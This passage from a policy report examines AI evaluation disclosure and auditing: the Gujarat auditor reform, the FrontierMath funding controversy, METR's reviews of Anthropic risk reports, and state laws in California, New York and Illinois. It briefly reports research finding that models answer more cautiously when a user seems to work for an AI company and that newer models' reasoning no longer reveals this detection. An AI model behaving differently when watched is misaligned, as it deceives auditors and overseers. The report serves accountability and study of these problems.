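Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. That fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

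The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, describes the effect as a 28% cut in emissions. It also reports that Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random.

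The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that part. The package also didn't increase participation. Each year, about 30% of the plants in the new system submitted no audit, a similar share to that in the old one.

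### What could carry over to AI

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would cover up to ten AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' estimated cost. The fund's independence would depend on its governance, however. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent non-profit run it, but they want the Frontier Model Forum to help start it. Companies could also stop paying into a voluntary fund if it chose auditors they disliked.

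Random assignment would be harder with only a handful of qualified auditors, some of whom might have worked for the developer or own its shares. A new auditor also needs time to understand the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better in complex fields such as financial auditing, and the same probably applies to AI.

Back-checks could work well for parts of an AI audit. A second team with the same access as the first could regrade a sample of answers, rerun some tests or repeat a few interviews. It would be better to recheck part of every audit, because checking one audit in five would be too little. At that rate, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked, but an AI auditor that wrote only two reports in a year and falsified both would have a 36% chance.

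An accuracy bonus requires a trusted answer to check the auditor's against. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures to measure the same pollutants. A bonus could similarly reward an AI auditor for correctly counting refusals or finding planted faults. It would work badly for judgements about whether a risk is acceptable, because auditors might learn to give whatever answer they expected from the second team.

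In Gujarat, more honest audit reports changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to be punished. If nobody acts on an unfavourable AI audit, a truthful auditor may have little effect on the developer.

### A sponsor with access to the answers

A conflict of interest can affect a test before anyone audits it. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which the two organisations reported very different scores for o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising after the o3 announcement.

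Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the arrangement. The Decoder reported the post's claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. Fortune covered the criticism in January 2025 in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025).

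In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He wrote that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. In its official statement, Epoch AI added that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but did not do so consistently.

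Readers of the December announcement didn't know that OpenAI had access to the problems, so they couldn't take it into account, though none of this establishes that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The access also gave OpenAI a potential advantage over rivals, because Epoch AI could test rivals' models but needed OpenAI's written permission to give those companies the questions.

Denying OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems was a sensible but limited remedy. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, its score on those 50 would have to fall to about 12% before the difference was clearly more than chance. OpenAI also had the wording of the 50 questions and could have used it to prepare a model for similar problems. A benchmark designer that takes money from a developer would do better to keep ownership of the questions and insist from the start on the right to disclose the funding.

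Readers now have more information about funding and access. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) states next to its chart that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also lists its donors and the amounts they gave.

### A published review of a developer's risk report

Outside reviewers who depend on a company's cooperation can still publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed that argument. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR also used private information from an earlier review.

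METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. METR was criticizing Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, not necessarily saying that the risk was high. Similarly, the laboratory model might be below its danger threshold, even though its score can't establish that.

METR published two versions of its review, one based on the report it first received and one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers. Publishing both is good practice because otherwise a developer can fix problems before publication and make its first attempt look better than it was. Both versions have an appendix on how METR carried out the review.

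METR was more positive about a different Anthropic report two months earlier. Its staff read the unredacted report, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved it in places.

These reviews show that an invited reviewer can give both favourable and unfavourable verdicts, but they are weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because the developer could have chosen not to invite anyone. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the report but had not done so, according to the commentator thezvi (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

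### Finding enough competent auditors

The size of the AI assurance industry can overstate the supply of auditors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, with about 12,500 employees, but third-party assurance firms are a relatively small part of it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on dedicated safety evaluations of frontier AI. They think the organisations doing this work, along with others, could cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest ones.

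The UK roadmap also describes the quality of assurance services as unclear. Some organisations issue certificates in AI assurance, but the UK's national accreditation service has accredited none of them. Firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and many have to train their own auditors. Clients often refuse to share information because they fear losing trade secrets.

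The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals because the standards for methods and firms are still developing. Certifying a method too early could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

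Progress has been slow compared with AI development. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government announced the group that will lay the foundations for the new profession, led by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a guide to information access was still under way after a year.

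Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and an oversight body that could inspect audits and withdraw credentials. They suggest training academics to expand the supply of auditors, and letting accredited firms use people without credentials for narrow technical tasks. These measures would help, but Chiodo believes an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By that standard, a firm of 20 people could audit only part of a frontier developer.

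Even a competent audit can quickly go out of date, since a developer may release another model or change its safeguards before the auditors finish their report. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could review a company's governance once or twice a year and each new model when it is released, while software monitors the live service continuously. For each finding, auditors would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the finding would lapse if any of those conditions changed.

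Models may also behave differently for auditors than for customers. Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, varied the user's identity but kept the tasks the same. The average effects were small, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

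Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could partly address both concerns by running their planned tests through ordinary customer accounts as well as their own and comparing the results.

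## Disclosure without a required audit

Competent auditors are scarce, so most evaluation results reach the public without an outside check. This happens under two arrangements that people often confuse. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer chooses what to publish and can stop at any time. Under mandatory disclosure without an audit, the law requires certain documents and punishes false ones, but nobody outside the company has to check them. The same model report can fall under both arrangements, so a procurement officer may not be able to tell which one produced it. The difference matters when a developer publishes nothing or publishes something false.

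### Voluntary frameworks and promises

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation uses Map to identify a system's risks and Measure to test for them. The Measure function asks the organisation to:

- choose suitable methods and metrics, starting with the most serious risks, and document any risk that it can't or won't measure
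- evaluate the system for qualities such as safety, security and reliability, and document the test sets, metrics and tools
- keep track of risks over time, including ones that appear after release
- gather feedback on whether the measurements themselves work

It also calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Either group is enough, so a company can follow the framework using only its own staff.

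For the laboratory test, the developer would have to document that nobody had measured hands-on help and involve a colleague from outside the team, but it could keep the whole record private. The framework is about good internal practice, and NIST doesn't collect the records or certify the organisations that keep them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes developers' answers under the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, but no auditor has to confirm them. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD launched the framework as a questionnaire about how developers follow that code. The questions cover how they identify and evaluate risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and report to the public. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Their answers mostly describe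 general practices, so the officer might learn that the developer tests for biological risk before release, but not that it made only one attempt at each test question.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Some of these frameworks include promises about test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from OpenAI, which promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for each major release. OpenAI decides when to redact or summarise these, which it may do "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

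### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

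*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the enacted law, requires a large developer to publish two kinds of document. The first, a frontier AI framework, must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. It must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

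The second document is a transparency report, which developers must publish no later than they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much third-party evaluators were involved, if at all.

A risk is "catastrophic" only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. This part of the law won't help a company learn how often a model gives bad medical advice.

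In the laboratory case, a summary might read: "We tested the model's skill with laboratory protocols. It scored 83%, below our threshold of 90%. No outside evaluators took part." That would arguably satisfy the law, which doesn't mention the number of attempts, the refusals, the grader's error rate or a confidence interval. The law encourages but doesn't require disclosure that meets or exceeds industry best practice, so a developer can ignore a standard such as STREAM.

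Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check a redaction later, but developers don't have to show the full text to any outsider when they redact it.

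New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". For example, New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

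California and New York both considered requiring audits. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have had outsiders check each year whether developers were following their own safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original New York bill also required third-party auditors. Neither final law requires audits, although Illinois has since adopted a requirement. California has passed other laws about AI auditors, but Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that none of them requires a developer to hire one.

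### What a false statement costs

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

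In New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk says the new office and the state attorney general will each enforce parts of the law against large developers.

California exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which matters because even a careful team can easily get a measurement wrong. It also makes the laboratory case hard to prosecute. The 83% figure is accurate, so the attorney general would have to argue that the summary was misleading because the team had planned five attempts and made only one. The developer could reply that many evaluators report single attempts.

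The case would be much easier if the developer's published framework required five attempts, because breaking the framework is itself a violation. Breaking an internal plan might not be. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague, which would make the frameworks less useful to readers.

The attorney general would first have to find out about the missing attempts. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require any official to check test results. The attorney general would most likely learn of the attempts from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. An evaluator who objected to cutting the attempts could use either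 route.

An employee may not know about the problem, or may not want to risk a career over it. ARI, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification, the law may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. ARI also quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which says that "transparency alone is insufficient". That report, by a group of experts, proposed "trust but verify" to California as a principle for AI policy.

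### How well companies kept their voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report publicly on their safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence, and two people independently scored every indicator. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores. They disagreed on the rest partly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those scores.

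The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, had the lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others in private. The average also includes full marks that several companies got for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't make models that produce either.

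Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of them had no public evidence of doing so. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure. Some secrecy about security is sensible. The larger problem is that the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that kept quiet had acted on them.

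### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 things they could disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, covers 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond to their scores, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

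The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has deteriorated, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, made some of the others stricter, and assessed a different group of companies. There is better evidence of decline in individual cases, such as AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model but in 2025 did not.

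The results on evaluations are more useful here than the total:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities, published at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
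| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |

Most companies publish test scores that help sell their products, but few publish what an outsider would need to check those scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits if they report risks. The Index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was accurate, so a high Index score doesn't mean that a company's test results are right.

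Companies and researchers prepared the reports for the Index in May and June 2025, before SB 53 became law. At least some of the risk figures should have improved since then, because large developers now have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law gives them no similar reason to publish code or prompts, or to report how much the test data overlaps with the training data.

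### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and treats it mainly as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

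The second half of this arrangement is much less developed than the first. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider basic questions unresolved, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Their report offers guidance on implementing the law but doesn't count how many companies complied, so it is weak evidence about whether model reports have improved. Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services.

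Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore does not have to report every alarming near miss.

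### Why silence should count as bad news

An economic argument, versions of which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, suggests that none of these laws should be necessary. Suppose every developer knows its own model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is average, with a score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 then have a reason to publish. Once they do, the models with unpublished scores average 25, so developers with scores above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developers with the worst scores don't publish, and customers correctly assume that an unpublished score is low.

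The argument works only if customers know what a developer could have disclosed, customers can check what it does disclose, and disclosure is cheap. One can work out what happens when a condition fails by finding the score *t* at which a developer gains nothing by publishing.

Take cost first. If publishing costs a developer as much as losing *c* points, and all developers with scores below *t* are silent, customers assume that a silent model scores *t*/2. At the dividing line:

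t − c = t/2

t = 2c

A cost of five points therefore keeps everyone with a score below 10 silent.

Now suppose publishing is free, but only half of the developers have run the test and customers can't tell which ones. Silence might mean a bad result or no result. Developers without a result average 50, which makes silence look better than it should. At the dividing line, *t* equals the average score of all the silent models:

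t = (50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100)

t ≈ 41

The table adds two other cases, using the same assumptions:

| Condition that fails | Who stays silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of five points | Developers with scores below 10 |
| Half of customers treat silence as a sign of an average model | Developers with scores below 33 |
| Customers know that only half of developers have a result, but not which half | Developers with no result, and those with scores below 41 |
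| Customers can't check scores, and lying is free | Nobody has to, because everyone can claim 100 |

Salad dressing labels provide evidence that unravelling can stop early. The economist Alan Mathios found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994, low-fat dressings carried them but many high-fat ones didn't. After the change, the dressings with the most fat lost sales, so shoppers had apparently not inferred that unlabelled dressings were likely to be high in fat.

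### Whether AI evaluations meet the conditions

Readers of AI evaluations often don't know what a developer could have disclosed. Customers who saw Llama 4's score on Chatbot Arena, for example, didn't know that Meta had privately tested 27 variants, so they couldn't treat the missing scores as a bad sign.

Singh and colleagues, who revealed these tests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also found that companies had unequal access to the leaderboard's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. Their experiments suggested that training on such data could greatly improve a model's performance on similar questions. Even a developer that published every score could therefore have had an advantage that readers couldn't see. Singh and colleagues recommended banning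 companies from withdrawing scores and limiting the number of private variants. Publishing the number of variants would also help, because customers would know how many results were missing.

SB 53 partly solves this problem. It requires a large developer to assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results, so readers can tell when a summary is missing. But the developer designs the assessments, and readers still don't know whether the developer tried other tests and dropped them.

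Checking is also difficult because readers can't rerun most of the tests, as the Index results show. Legal penalties make lying more expensive but have little effect on the chance of getting caught. If a false statement had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, a $1 million penalty would have an expected cost of $100,000. Brundage and colleagues' cheapest audit would cost at least three times as much. A company caught lying about catastrophic risk could also lose customers and staff, which might cost it far more than the fine.

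The cost of disclosure varies a lot. Writing down that the temperature was 1 costs nothing. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, which suggests that the paperwork is affordable, though a frontier company may have more secrets to protect. For most developers, the main cost probably comes after publication, when a bad result can lead to lawsuits, lost sales or, in the laboratory case, an obligation to pay for stronger safeguards.

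The theory also assumes that customers will reward safety, which is plausible when they bear the risk themselves. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks. Four companies are too few to establish this, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

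Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who never bought the model. A procurement officer whose company uses it to write invoices gains almost nothing if it becomes less helpful to a bioterrorist, so the officer has little reason to pay extra for that or to avoid developers that don't publish their results. Unravelling, in which buyers' distrust of silence pushes developers to disclose, is therefore least likely for the results that matter most to the public, which is a strong reason to require their disclosure.

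### What disclosure does well

Disclosure rules can take effect quickly. SB 53 became law at the end of September 2025 and applied to developers three months later. The earlier version of the bill would have required audits only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. A rule that produces imperfect information now may be more useful than a better rule that starts in four years, especially when models change every few months.

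Disclosure is also cheap. A developer can meet SB 53's reporting duty with a model report that it would probably have published anyway, while even a limited audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The difference in cost is small for a company with billions in revenue but could matter to a smaller one.

Disclosure without a required audit also leaves room for methods to change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For example, OpenAI released the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and had stopped recommending it by 2026, so a law that required developers to use it would have gone out of date within two years. Auditors face a similar problem because they need criteria to audit against. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals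 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment as an open technical and policy challenge.

Finally, publication lets many people look for mistakes. An audit is done by one team with a limited scope, but rival companies, academics and hobbyists can all check a published result. Outsiders have already used public logs to trace the effects of the SWE-bench loophole, and used published expert scores to put Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in context.

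Public scrutiny can also lead companies to release new information. In the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, companies disclosed an average of 16.6 items they hadn't made public before. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of those disclosures, which no law required.

This kind of scrutiny depends on how much a developer publishes. No matter how many people read the three-sentence summary of the laboratory test, none of them could tell from it that the model had refused five questions. California could fix much of this without mandating audits if it required each summary to state the number of attempts, refusals and cut-off answers, the grader's error rates and a confidence interval. The developer has already recorded most of these figures.

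## Carrying out an audit that the law requires

Even a more detailed summary would be the developer's own account of its test. Illinois will be the first US state to require an independent audit of large AI developers. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audit every year. Much of the rest of the law resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

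### What the auditor examines, and from when

Law firms describe the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) refers to third-party audits of AI models, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the auditor checks a developer's compliance. The second description matches the statute, which does not require the auditor to test a model. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, which are the procedures and lines of responsibility meant to make staff follow the rules.

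MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement in 2028. The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework starts on 1 January 2028. Transparency reports have no separate start date, so developers have to publish them from 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July as the signing date and the other two firms give 6 July, which makes no practical difference.

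An auditor hired in January 2028 would therefore have a year of transparency reports to examine but hardly any record of how the developer had followed its Illinois framework. Large developers should have had a similar framework in California since 2026, which would help the auditor prepare. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor's report. A developer could wait until December 2028 to hire one, and the public might not see the report until well into 2029.

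### Coverage and the choice of auditor

The requirement covers the same large developers as California's SB 53, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the total. A company that newly meets these conditions has 90 days to hire an auditor. A start-up that spends billions on training doesn't need an auditor until its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

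From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The procurement officer can use the list to check whether a supplier will need an audit.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings.

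The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but less clearly covers a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee, the kind of conflict Enron's auditor had. The Act also has no licensing system for auditors, no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same one, and no waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job with the developer.

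### Access and criteria

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of everything it published with redactions. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These rules are sensible for hazardous test questions, but if a developer applied them to every document, the auditor would struggle to support a finding six months later. The Act has no procedure for settling disputes about access.

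"Materials" plainly includes the dated plan for the laboratory test, the logs and the minutes of the release meeting. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model. An auditor could argue that interviews are necessary, because they must assess in the report whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. But a developer that wanted to refuse interviews would have some support in the Act's wording.

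The criteria come partly from Section 10, which mostly covers documents and deadlines, and partly from the developer's own framework, which the developer must follow. As in California, the developer decides what to promise in its framework, and no official has to agree that 90% is a sensible threshold. If the framework is vague, the auditor has little to check.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few of these exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to choose and defend their own methods.

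The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer complies with the section of the Act that requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, or with the section that protects whistleblowers. The framework must still describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

### Testing compliance

An auditor would probably begin by turning each requirement and each promise in the framework into something to check. Here are five examples, with invented deviations:

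| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report no later than the model's release | Release logs and the web page's history | The report appeared three days late |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Every version of the framework | The developer raised a threshold in March and published the change in June |
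| Follow the framework | Test records and minutes of the release decision | Managers approved the release before the test had finished |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The full results behind each public summary | The summary omits a second test that the model failed |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Copies and dates of each summary | Staff used a new model for five months before the developer reported on it |

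To assess internal controls, an auditor judges whether a procedure would work if staff followed it, and then whether they did follow it. Suppose a developer requires its head of safety to sign every change to a test plan. The procedure looks sound on paper, but four of the 40 changes staff made during the year have no signature. An auditor who checks five changes at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 15 raises the chance to 86%. The Act doesn't set a sample size, so readers can look for it in the auditor's description of its methods.

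An auditor could do all of this without querying the model. Rerunning the laboratory test might be worthwhile if the logs looked odd, but the auditor would first have to convince the developer that access to the model was reasonably necessary.

### Findings, publication and penalties

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor has to explain them and make any recommendations for improvement. The report must also contain:

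- a detailed assessment of internal controls
- the names of the people who carried out the audit
- any conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could reasonably disagree about a transparency report published three days late. The Act also doesn't make permission to sell a model depend on the audit's result.

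Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, on much the same grounds as in California. The Act gives the auditor no role in reviewing the redactions, though an auditor could negotiate the right to publish a statement about them, like the one METR made in its pilot assessment of four companies.

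Even state officials may not see the full report. They can request a copy, but the developer may redact it for the same reasons. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement and failing to follow the developer's own framework. An unfavourable audit report could therefore provide evidence for a lawsuit. The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor.

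These penalties are small for such large companies. The maximum first fine is roughly equal to the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it had saved. But it would also risk damage to its reputation and a larger fine the following year, and those risks would probably matter more to most developers.

### A federal bill with two kinds of check

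Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a yearly compliance audit would examine whether a large developer follows its framework. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the government would also assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July 2026. LegiScan showed no further progress by September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

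The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, with almost the same list of contents for the report. But there are several important differences:

- It would apply to frontier developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, so it would cover some start-ups that Illinois leaves out.
- The auditor would have a right to interview staff and examine systems as well as read documents.
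- The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write easy rules for themselves.
- The auditor would check compliance with the framework only, whereas the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports and misleading statements.
- Each day of a violation would count separately towards penalties of up to $1 million, so a developer that was 30 days late in hiring an auditor could owe $30 million.

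The IVO assessment would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A company that spent $15 billion but earned only $2 billion would need only the compliance audit, however dangerous its model was.

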